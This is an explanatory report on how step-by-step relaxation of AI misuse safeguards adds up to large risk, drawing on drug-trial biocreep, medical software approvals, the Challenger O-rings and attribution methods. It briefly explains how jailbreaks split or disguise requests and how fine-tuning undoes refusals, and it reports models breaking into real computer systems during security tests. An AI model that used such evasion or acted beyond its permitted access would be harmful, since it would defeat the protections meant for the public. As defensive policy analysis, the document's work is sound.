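# Cumulative risk when an AI developer relaxes its deployed safeguards step by step

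## Deployed safeguards and the ways developers relax them

A deployed safeguard is any measure that limits harm from an AI model already in use. Companies that offer models to the public use several kinds to prevent misuse: the model refuses certain requests, other software screens its inputs and outputs, staff close abusive accounts, and some abilities are available only to customers whose identity the company has checked. Developers keep adjusting these safeguards after launch, and many of the adjustments are relaxations, meaning deliberate changes that remove, narrow or weaken a safeguard.

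A single relaxation is usually small, and the developer usually has a sensible reason for it. But ten changes that each add a little risk may add a lot together, and the person who approves the tenth may compare it only with the ninth. Regulators of nuclear plants and air pollution have worked on versions of this problem for decades. It became a concrete problem in AI between June and September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, released models under strict safeguards and said at launch that they planned to loosen them.

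### What surrounds a deployed model

Refusal training changes the model itself. After its initial training on an enormous body of text, a model will answer almost any request. The developer then trains it on sample exchanges in which dangerous requests are declined. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, notes that this training also makes models refuse some harmless requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and users can sometimes get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises the request or splits it into innocent-looking pieces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that retraining a model on a few dozen harmful examples can undo its refusals.

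Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model, that check the user's request or the model's answer for forbidden subjects. When a classifier detects one, the system can withhold the answer. Anthropic chose a milder response for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. A request that triggers a classifier goes to a weaker model, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

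Monitoring is slower and looks across many conversations. According to Clifford, a user who repeatedly triggers the filters may get a warning, temporarily reduced access, or a ban. All of this requires records, so with Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests.

Access limits determine who may use what. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay by the AI security firm Irregular, lists five responses to a doubtful request, from most to least permissive: allow it, allow it with monitoring, allow it only for verified users, refuse it with monitoring, or refuse it outright. Verification can range from a phone number to the full identity checks that banks use.

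Developers combine these layers. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI uses refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of suspicious use. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The pass-through rate, which is the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard fails to stop, was therefore 8.5% for Astra and 41% for Sol. These rates cover only refusals, on OpenAI's own test set. Classifiers may catch some of the remaining attempts, but a determined attacker will look for prompts that the test set lacks.

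### The forms a relaxation takes

The simplest way to relax a safeguard is to raise the threshold for blocking requests. A classifier commonly scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks everything that scores above the threshold. Raising it lets through harmless requests with middling scores, along with harmful ones that scored about the same.

A developer can also shorten the list of blocked subjects. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), it announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and that biology requests now fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. The update gave up part of what Anthropic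 calls a safety margin, which is material it had blocked even though it was very likely benign. The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks and doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. On those, Anthropic offers only its assurance that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful research content and for dual-use content, which could serve good or bad ends.

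Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards on 1 September, when *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced Fable 5's successor and the company began to let users search software for vulnerabilities with it. Requests to write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in, still go to a weaker model. Anthropic expects about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding product. At one point it presents that figure as a fall in false positives, meaning harmless requests that a classifier wrongly blocks, but it also says that part of the fall comes from permitting vulnerability discovery. The figure therefore combines the effects of a more accurate classifier and a more permissive policy.

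Developers can also reduce logging. Under the same September announcement, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, three months after Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory. This is a temporary arrangement until Anthropic introduces a system in which customers store the records on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. Anthropic says the new system will still be excellent at preventing misuse. In April 2026, by contrast, TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI would keep permissive cyber access tighter wherever it retains no data, because it has less insight there into who is using the model and why.

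Exemptions lift a safeguard for a chosen group but keep it for the public. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with more permissive safeguards for vetted users. Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic already gives defensive security workers some of its smaller models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it plans to add Mythos-class models. A parallel program for the life sciences, in partnership with the US government, has enrolled its first participants. OpenAI described its counterpart, Daybreak, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026). Daybreak's Blue tier removes the classifiers that screen cyber requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its Red tier adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. Members of both tiers go through identity checks, accept monitoring and sign legal attestations, and OpenAI concedes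 that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage".

A developer can also relax safeguards by extending an existing exemption to more people. OpenAI planned this for Astra from the start, writing in *Path to Astra* that it expected the launch safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities first. Daybreak Blue members would get them once OpenAI was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", as it told Fortune (2026). Under that wording, OpenAI decides when the condition is met. On 3 September, with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized Daybreak access, training and support. It has since reported in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland have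 access to its cyber models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, first to a limited number of Red customers. Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as a version of Astra for authorized vulnerability research. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying CyberScoop, lists new identity requirements and extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced with the model. Developers often loosen some safeguards and tighten others in the same release, so a fair count has to include both kinds of change.

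### Why developers relax safeguards

Developers usually relax safeguards because they block legitimate work. Many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A security researcher who asks how a certain kind of memory error can lead to a break-in uses much the same words as a criminal would. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. One of Anthropic's coding benchmarks gives a rough measure of how much blocking hinders ordinary users. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model with different safeguards, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap.

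Over-blocking can also reduce safety. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks that the team had already observed. This account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in telling it, but a safeguard that keeps a defender from finding a flaw does leave that flaw open to anyone else who finds it. Relaxing cybersecurity safeguards can therefore lower some risks while raising others, and counting only the added misuse will overstate the harm.

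Money and competition also give developers reasons to relax safeguards. Irregular observes that excessively restrictive policies drive away valuable customers, and that verification and monitoring take more resources than a simple yes or no. Record-keeping also reduces customers' privacy. Developers face competition from rivals, including open-weight models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use such models.

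Sometimes a developer has evidence that a measure adds little. Irregular argues that basic hacking techniques, the sort an undergraduate course covers, are so easy to find elsewhere that refusing to explain them prevents almost nothing. That seems right for basic techniques. Evidence of this kind can mislead, however, when several safeguards cover the same ground, and OpenAI's own figures for Daybreak show how. The company measured how often its models complete requests for advanced cyber work such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol with all its safeguards completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue access, and so without the classifiers, it completed 2.0%, because the model itself went on refusing nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Someone who saw only the first two numbers might conclude that the classifiers were close to useless. Around a model that answers 95% of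 such requests they would presumably matter a great deal. (A completed request is not an attack, of course, and Daybreak's users are vetted.)

Strict safeguards at launch can also let a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic explains that it started with a very broad biology classifier because building a better one first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. On that account, the early relaxations remove a safety margin that nobody meant to keep, and it would be unfair to treat every one of them as a retreat from safety. The argument depends on someone knowing how large the margin was and noticing when it is gone.

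### ChatGPT's adult mode

Some announced relaxations never take effect. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful to many people without such problems. He said OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, noted that the company was already under scrutiny for its chatbot's effects on users.

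OpenAI's plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT loosened one safeguard and relied on another, a system that predicts whether a user is a minor. OpenAI rolled out that system in January 2026, as Shrivastava recounts in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, but by then adult mode had missed its December launch date, and OpenAI delayed it again in March. The age check had at one point misclassified about 12% of people, according to Telepolis' *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona*. With up to 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have let millions of minors through. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that the system also mistook some adults for teenagers.

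On 26 March, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that there was still no launch date in early September. A relaxation that a company announces and then drops adds no risk to the deployment, so a count of relaxations should start from what users can actually do.

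### Baseline, incremental risk and total risk

Accidental gaps and amendments to a company's written safety policy are easy to confuse with relaxations. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards for those tests, but the open internet connection was a misconfiguration that nobody had approved. An approval process covers only proposed changes, so a developer can count an accidental gap only after discovering it, even though the gap raised the risk all along. An amendment to the written safety policy changes what the company may do later but leaves its current safeguards unchanged.

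The baseline is the reference state against which a relaxation is measured, together with that state's level of risk. Incremental risk is the rise in risk from one relaxation, compared with the state just before it. Total risk is the risk of the current deployment, with all relaxations so far included.

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts at misuse in a year, all equally harmful, and the safeguards at launch let 10 succeed. The developer raises a classifier's threshold, and 12 succeed. Exempting a group of customers then raises the number to 15, and cutting back logs raises it to 19. The incremental risks are 2, 3 and 4 extra successes a year, and the total risk is 19. If the developer uses a fixed baseline, comparing every change with the safeguards at launch, it sees a rise from 10 to 19 at the last step. If it uses a rolling baseline, comparing each change with the last approved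 state, it sees a rise from 15 to 19 and has no reason to look further back.

Total risk also changes when safeguards stay the same but the model becomes more capable. Fable 5.1 launched with both looser cyber safeguards and greater ability, and Anthropic describes the underlying model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it has released. A request that the classifiers allowed in September could therefore do more damage than the same request in June.

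## Judging each reduction on its own, and why a series can pass

The simplest way to judge a relaxation is by how much risk it adds. The developer estimates the increase in risk and approves the change if the increase is below a limit that applies to every step, such as 10% of the risk just before the change.

### What the test does well

The test needs far less information than an estimate of total risk. Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model next year, or how much harm a successful attempt will do. If a relaxation changes neither, both cancel when the developer divides the new risk by the old, leaving only the ratio of the two pass-through rates. The developer can measure that ratio by sending the same harmful prompts to the system before and after the change. If 100 of 10,000 prompts got through before and 108 get through after, risk has risen by about 8% and the relaxation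 passes.

This is quick enough to do for every classifier update. A full assessment takes much longer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations in a full assessment.

The comparison takes more prompts when the rates are low. A developer who uses a separate set of prompts for each version needs roughly 160,000 prompts per set, by the usual sample-size formula, to tell a pass-through rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1%. Sending the same prompts to both versions greatly reduces the number needed.

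### From each step to the whole series

A developer that has approved every step may conclude that the result is acceptable too. Written out, the argument is:

1. The deployment was acceptably safe at launch.
2. Each relaxation raised risk by at most 10% over the state just before it.
3. If one state is acceptably safe, a state with at most 10% more risk is also acceptably safe.
4. Therefore the deployment is acceptably safe after the last relaxation.

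The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first two may well be true, but the third must fail at some point if any level of risk is too high. Suppose "acceptably safe" means at most 20 successful attacks a year. The third premise then holds for a state with 12 attacks, because 10% more is about 13, but fails for a state with 19, because 10% more is about 21.

The claim that any 10% rise in risk is acceptable looks plausible because it resembles the claim that a 10% rise is a small change. The second claim is true at every step, but it only compares each level of risk with the one before it. Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. Nobody can say which grain matters, but a developer can set a ceiling for risk, even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary, and identify the step that exceeds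 it.

There is a better defense of the series, which is that every relaxation did more good than harm. If that is true of each step, it is true of all of them together. But the step-by-step test doesn't establish it, because the test ignores benefits. The claim also gets harder to sustain as the series goes on. A 10% step adds more harm in absolute terms when risk is already high, and by then the developer has probably made the most useful changes. (Safeguards can also overlap, in which case increases that the developer measured separately, before making any of the changes, may not add up to the true total.)

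### Compounding and splitting

Suppose, as before, that 10 misuse attempts a year succeed at launch. The developer then relaxes its safeguards in steps and uses the full 10% each time.

| Approved relaxations | Successful attempts a year | Rise over previous state | Rise over launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 11.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 12.1 | 10% | 21% |
| 8 | 21.4 | 10% | 114% |
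| 20 | 67.3 | 10% | 573% |

After 20 approvals, the risk is about 6.7 times its level at launch (1.1^20). If each step had added 10% of the launch risk instead, the total would have only tripled. The risk grows faster with a rolling baseline because each increase raises the allowance for the next step. If there were ten successful attempts a year at launch, the first step would be allowed to add one a year and the twentieth about six.

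By the same arithmetic, a developer can get a large change through by splitting it up. Doubling the risk in one step fails the test by a wide margin, but eight increases of about 9.1% each also double it, and each one passes. A developer may do this without bad intent, since engineers often break up large changes to make them easier to test and undo. Lowering the limit to 1% per step only slows the process, since the risk can still double in 70 steps.

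With a fixed baseline and the same 10% limit, the reviewer approves the first relaxation in the table and refuses the second, because 12.1 is 21% above launch. The rule is in effect a total-risk limit of 11 successes a year. That would be too strict for a developer that launched with a margin it always meant to give up, as Anthropic says it did with Fable 5's biology classifier. Such a developer could allow a larger rise over launch, but it would then have to justify a specific level of total risk, which nobody has to do under the rolling test. The "boiling frog" objection to judging a model against competitors' models is also about a moving baseline, because every release by a competitor can change it.

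### When the test is sound

The step-by-step test works if the series is short. Three steps that each raise risk by up to 10% raise it by at most 33% in total. A developer that would tolerate a doubling of risk, and knows it will make no more than 20 relaxations, can set the per-step limit at 3.5%. It then has to stay within 20, which is difficult with software that changes all the time.

A shrinking allowance also works. If the first step may add 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the total rise never exceeds about 21%, however many steps follow. The allowances have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Allowances of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on shrink too slowly, although the risk would take more than 600 steps to double.

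A separate limit on total risk is probably the most practical arrangement. The developer uses the step-by-step test as a quick filter and also checks total risk before approving any reduction. If the limit is twice the launch risk, seven full-size steps pass and the eighth fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses such a limit. Its hypothetical developer doesn't deploy an assistant whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and after release it has to fix safeguards or restrict access before the estimate passes that threshold.

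Rules that require a new assessment only after a big change have the same weakness as a per-step limit. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested a lightweight assessment before "large updates" to a deployed model, which a series of small updates might never trigger. It also suggested repeating the assessment regularly, for example every three months, which would cover small changes as well as large ones. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes a framework that used to require a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute and now requires a risk report every three to six months. The announcement gave the new schedule but did not mention that the old trigger was gone. Regular reports catch slow accumulation if they compare the current state with a baseline older than the last report.

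The EU Code's rule on small differences between models may limit chains of small changes. A company can skip parts of the assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and it may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. But the reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because of its similarity therefore can't normally become the reference for the next one. The Code doesn't present this rule as protection against gradual drift. The rule is about new models, although it does count differences in their safeguards.

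### Biocreep in drug trials

The closest well-studied analogue comes from medicine. Once an effective drug exists for a deadly disease, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. They use a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is at most slightly worse. Doctors may accept some loss of effectiveness if the new drug is easier to take or has fewer side effects, much as an AI developer accepts some risk to make a model more useful. The largest loss they will accept is called the non-inferiority margin.

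If drug B passes a non-inferiority trial against drug A, and drug C then passes one against drug B, each may be slightly less effective than the one before. Statisticians call the accumulated loss biocreep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart-disease trials, raises the same concern about stents and artificial valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one, often with wide margins.

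Regulators try to keep the margin small. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, their guidelines typically aim to preserve at least half of the comparator's effect. Regulators also consider what loss is clinically acceptable, and they apply the stricter of the two margins. But if each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, the effect that must be preserved can shrink each time. Three drugs in a row that each keep exactly half of the previous drug's effect would leave an eighth of the original effect.

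A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so researchers can't observe how well the comparator is working. They take its effect from older trials and assume it still holds, which is called the constancy assumption. This assumption can fail because the patients differ or because other treatment has improved. The equivalent for AI is to assume that a classifier still stops the same share of attacks as it did at launch. That seems less safe than the medical assumption, since attackers look for ways around a classifier and share what they find.

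Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often such a chain ends badly. Each series had one placebo-controlled trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, with 500 patients in each arm. In the first trial, patients on placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. A later drug passed only if its trial showed that it kept at least half of the current standard's effect. The researchers drew the true effects of the new drugs from nine distributions, some more pessimistic than others, and ran each setting 1,000 times. They called a drug ineffective if the rate of bad outcomes on placebo was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug, and harmful if the rate was lower on placebo than on the drug.

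As long as constancy held, biocreep was rare. In seven of the nine distributions, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 1.1% of the series, even when each trial stopped after 100 outcomes. In the worst distribution, the rate was 6.0%, falling to 1.0% when trials ran to 500 outcomes.

These trials had two protections that a plain rolling baseline lacks. A new drug became the standard only if its estimated effect was larger than the old one's, and the test carried forward the estimated effect against placebo, along with the uncertainty from every earlier trial in the chain. The second protection may matter more, because the results barely changed when the researchers chose whichever approved drug gave an ineffective new drug its best chance. Ignoring the accumulated uncertainty did much more damage, raising the share of series with an ineffective drug from 16.3% to 30.7% in one setting.

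That setting also broke the constancy assumption. The share of patients in whom the drugs worked fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Larger trials no longer helped much, and an ineffective drug was still approved in 10.2% of the series when trials ran to 500 outcomes. In one setting examined more closely, the first ineffective drug typically appeared in the ninth of the eleven trials, so checking only the first few would usually have revealed no problem.

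The variation closest to staged relaxation made new drugs somewhat weaker, on average, than the current standard, instead of drawing them from a fixed pool. With constancy broken and new drugs fairly similar in quality, no series approved an ineffective drug when drugs came from the fixed pool, but 23.3% did under this variation, and 12.7% approved a harmful one. When the new drugs varied widely in quality, the same change reduced the problem, presumably because some of them were much better. Relaxations lack that upside because each one weakens the current safeguards, so the rarity of biocreep under constancy offers little reassurance about AI safeguards.

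Non-inferiority trials have another weakness that a developer's tests can share. If a trial can't distinguish a good drug from a bad one, a test for superiority will probably fail, but a test for non-inferiority may pass because the two groups look alike. *Through the looking glass* describes this as the lack of an internal check. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Similarly, if a developer tests with old jailbreaks that no longer work on either version, the results will show no difference between the versions, even if the relaxation has made other attacks more effective.

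The usual remedy for biocreep is to go back to the original effect. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, argues that researchers should base margins at least partly on placebo-controlled data for the comparator, not only on its result in an earlier head-to-head trial. European regulators suggest including a placebo group where that is ethical. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* addresses a closer parallel to relaxing a safeguard, in which researchers keep shortening a treatment and compare each duration with the last one that passed. It proposes testing all the durations in the same trial. An AI developer could similarly test its launch, current and proposed safeguards against the same up-to-date attacks.

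### Repeated software updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied the idea to diagnostic software, which a manufacturer can update far more often than a drug. The paper simulated a program with separate accuracy scores for detecting disease and for clearing healthy patients. An update could pass if it improved one score and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

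In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the scores swapped roles each time. With a rolling baseline, the policy approved about nine updates on average, and both scores fell from about 79% to 72%, a larger drop than the test permits in any single step. With a fixed baseline, it approved about one update, and accuracy stayed near 78%.

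The fixed baseline did badly in another simulation, where updates improved the program for a while and then alternately worsened and improved it. The program ended at about 75% on both scores, compared with 80% with a rolling baseline. Once the program had improved, an update could undo most of the gain and still look acceptable compared with the original. Similarly, an AI developer that tightens its safeguards after launch could later undo the improvement and still pass a comparison with the launch version.

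Feng and colleagues addressed this by comparing each update with every version approved so far, which kept accuracy close to the best policy's in both simulations. A developer using this method would always compare a proposed reduction with the safest earlier state, among others. That works well after safeguards have been tightened, but may be too strict if the launch was deliberately cautious. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that this kind of statistical error control holds only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, and attackers who change their methods would violate that condition. Feng and colleagues also concede that their method can't control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average accuracy. As one possible answer, they suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple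 of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### The Challenger O-rings

A baseline can also shift in people's minds, without any written rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in 1996 that this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarizes her account. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping the boosters. Engineers knew the seals had problems, and after each flight they examined what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

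A year without an accident is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. If a deployment has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, it will get through the year without one 99% of the time. After 20 relaxations that each multiply that chance by 1.1, the chance is 6.7%, and the deployment will still get through a year without a catastrophe 93% of the time. A team that takes each such year as proof that the last relaxation was harmless will probably keep believing this for a long time.

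Vaughan's explanation has rivals. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* reports that the leading theory before her book was groupthink, in which a confident group discounts outsiders and censors its own doubts. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes the conventional account she rejected, in which managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. Some of the facts fit that account. In the hours before launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Those engineers had plainly not come to accept the risk of launching in such cold. Vaughan answers that NASA followed its normal decision process and that the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

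The disagreement affects how an approval process should be designed. If NASA's standards slipped without anyone noticing, a written comparison with the original standard might have exposed the change. If the managers understood the warning and overrode it, they could have overridden a fixed baseline too, and the engineers would have needed the power to stop the launch.

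## Recomputing total risk with every removal included

A limit on total risk is useful only if the developer can work out the total after each relaxation. Adding up the increases that reviewers estimated for the individual relaxations usually gives the wrong total, because the protection one safeguard provides depends on which others are still in place.

### Total risk as a function of the safeguards in force

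Reliability engineers faced this problem in nuclear plants. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses a function that takes the whole set of failed components and gives the probability that the system is down. The whole set matters because a plant has many backups, so very few components can bring the system down alone, and the effect of losing one depends on which others have already failed.

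An AI deployment works the same way. If S is the set of safeguards in force, with their current settings, total risk is

R(S) = N × P(S) × H

where N is the number of serious misuse attempts in a year, P(S) is the share that gets past all the safeguards, and H is the average harm from a successful attempt. If all successes are equally harmful, H can be 1, and total risk is simply the number of successful attempts.

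P(S) is the product of the safeguards' pass-through rates when the safeguards fail independently, meaning that an attempt that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If some customers have exemptions, the developer can calculate the risk for each group of users and add the results, since each attempt comes from only one group.

### Three relaxations that multiply

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year. The model's refusals miss 20% of them, the classifier misses 10% of those, and account monitoring misses 25% of the attempts that get past both. The developer is considering removing monitoring, loosening the classifier until it misses 30%, and loosening refusals until they miss 40%.

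| Change from launch | Calculation | Successful attempts a year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 | 5 | – |
| Remove monitoring | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 20 | 15 |
| Loosen classifier | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 | 15 | 10 |
| Loosen refusals | 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25 | 10 | 5 |
| All three | 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 120 | 115 |

The three separate increases add up to 30, so a reviewer who adds them to the launch risk will predict 35 successful attempts, but the real number is 120.

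The missing 85 are attacks that succeed only after two or more relaxations, so testing each relaxation separately against the launch safeguards misses all of them. For example, some attacks get past the refusals but would be stopped by either the launch classifier or monitoring alone. They succeed only if the developer both loosens the classifier and removes monitoring. Thirty attacks a year need both of these changes (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.75, where the second 0.2 is the extra share that the looser classifier lets through). Another 15 need the changes to monitoring and refusals, 10 need the changes to the classifier and refusals, and 30 need all three.

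Multiplying the risk ratios works better here than adding the differences. Removing monitoring multiplies the risk by 4, loosening the classifier multiplies it by 3, and loosening refusals multiplies it by 2. Together they multiply it by 24, which gives the correct total of 120. This only works if the safeguards fail independently.

The same arithmetic helps explain why removing GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers made so little difference in OpenAI's Daybreak figures.

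### Order, blame and credit

The increases do add up if the developer measures each one from the state left by the previous change. Removing monitoring raises the total from 5 to 20, a rise of 15. Loosening the classifier then raises it to 60, a rise of 40, and loosening refusals raises it to 120, a rise of 60. The sum is 115, the true rise. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because each intermediate total is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The drawback, as Christiansen (2023) points out in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, is that each contribution depends on the order of the changes, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another.

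| Relaxation | Rise if made first | Rise if made last | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove monitoring | 15 | 90 | 47.5 |
| Loosen classifier | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Loosen refusals | 5 | 60 | 27.5 |
| Sum | 30 | 230 | 115 |

This makes it hard to blame any one change for the extra 115 attacks. The team that loosened refusals made the mildest of the three changes, but in the order above its change came last and accounted for more than half of the rise. If it had come first, it would have accounted for 5 attacks. A developer that holds each team responsible for the increase its change causes therefore gives every team a reason to make its change before the others do.

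Crediting the reversal of a change has the same problem. The "made last" column also shows how many attacks a year the developer would now prevent by undoing one relaxation and leaving the other two in place. Restoring monitoring would prevent the most, 90, so it is the best single choice. But the three figures add up to 230, twice the number of attacks that all three relaxations caused, because an attack that any one of several safeguards would have stopped is counted once for each of them.

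Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease each risk factor causes. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, used survey data on 2,217 Americans aged 40 or older, 279 of whom had cardiovascular disease. They removed seven risk factors from a statistical model one at a time and recorded how many cases disappeared at each step. Being 60 or older accounted for 54% of the cases when removed first and 13% when removed last. Reversing the order also raised smoking's share from 4% to 21%. The seven factors together accounted for 90% in both orders. When each share was calculated separately with a simple formula, the shares added up to 260%, and still to 194% after adjusting for the other factors.

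Rückinger and his coauthors prefer to average over every possible order, which gives age a share of 31%. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. The last column of the table shows it for the three relaxations. It is probably the fairest basis for dividing responsibility, because the shares add up to the total and no team is rewarded for going first. It also takes a lot of computation. *Explaining heatwaves with machine learning* (2023), which uses the method to rank weather predictors, notes that an exact calculation requires a separate model for every combination of predictors. Three relaxations have 8 combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

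Under a total-risk limit, the developer only has to estimate the risk of the combination of safeguards it would have after the proposed change. The increase over the current risk still helps the developer weigh the change against its benefits. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests the equivalent calculation for health measures that authorities introduce one at a time.

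A later relaxation can also undermine an earlier approval. In the example, removing monitoring seemed to add little risk because a strict classifier was still in place, but that reason no longer holds once the developer loosens the classifier. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) addresses this problem for nuclear plants. A plant that requests approval for several changes as a bundle should assess them both individually and together. If it later modifies part of an approved bundle, it should also check whether the bundle is still acceptable. An AI developer could similarly record which safeguards each approval relied on, and reopen the approval when one of them changes.

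### When adding overstates the total

Adding the separate increases can also overstate total risk. Suppose a developer removes a classifier from its coding product and, in a separate decision, removes the same classifier for outside programs that call the model directly. Either removal alone would allow 40 more successful attacks a year, but 37 of those attacks are the same in both cases because the attackers would use whichever route was open. If there were 5 successful attacks a year before the removals, adding the two increases gives a total of 85, while the true total is 48.

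Whichever change comes second adds only 3 attacks, so a reviewer could reasonably approve it. If the developer later tries to undo the damage by closing either route alone, it prevents only 3 attacks, because almost everyone moves to the other route. Closing both prevents 43, but a developer that tries one closure at a time may conclude that neither route matters much.

Medical studies show similar overlaps. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a study of chronic cough in which smoking alone accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. Dust's share is therefore 10.0% if it is counted after smoking, but it might be larger if dust were counted first.

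Adding percentages can give the wrong total even when the risks don't overlap. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives a made-up example of two hazards that never affect the same worker. Separate calculations attribute 16.7% of cancers to one hazard and 37.5% to the other, which adds up to 54.2%, but the correct joint figure is 44.5%. Each separate calculation leaves out the cancers caused by the other hazard, so each percentage is a share of too small a total. A developer would make a similar mistake by adding two percentage increases measured from different baselines.

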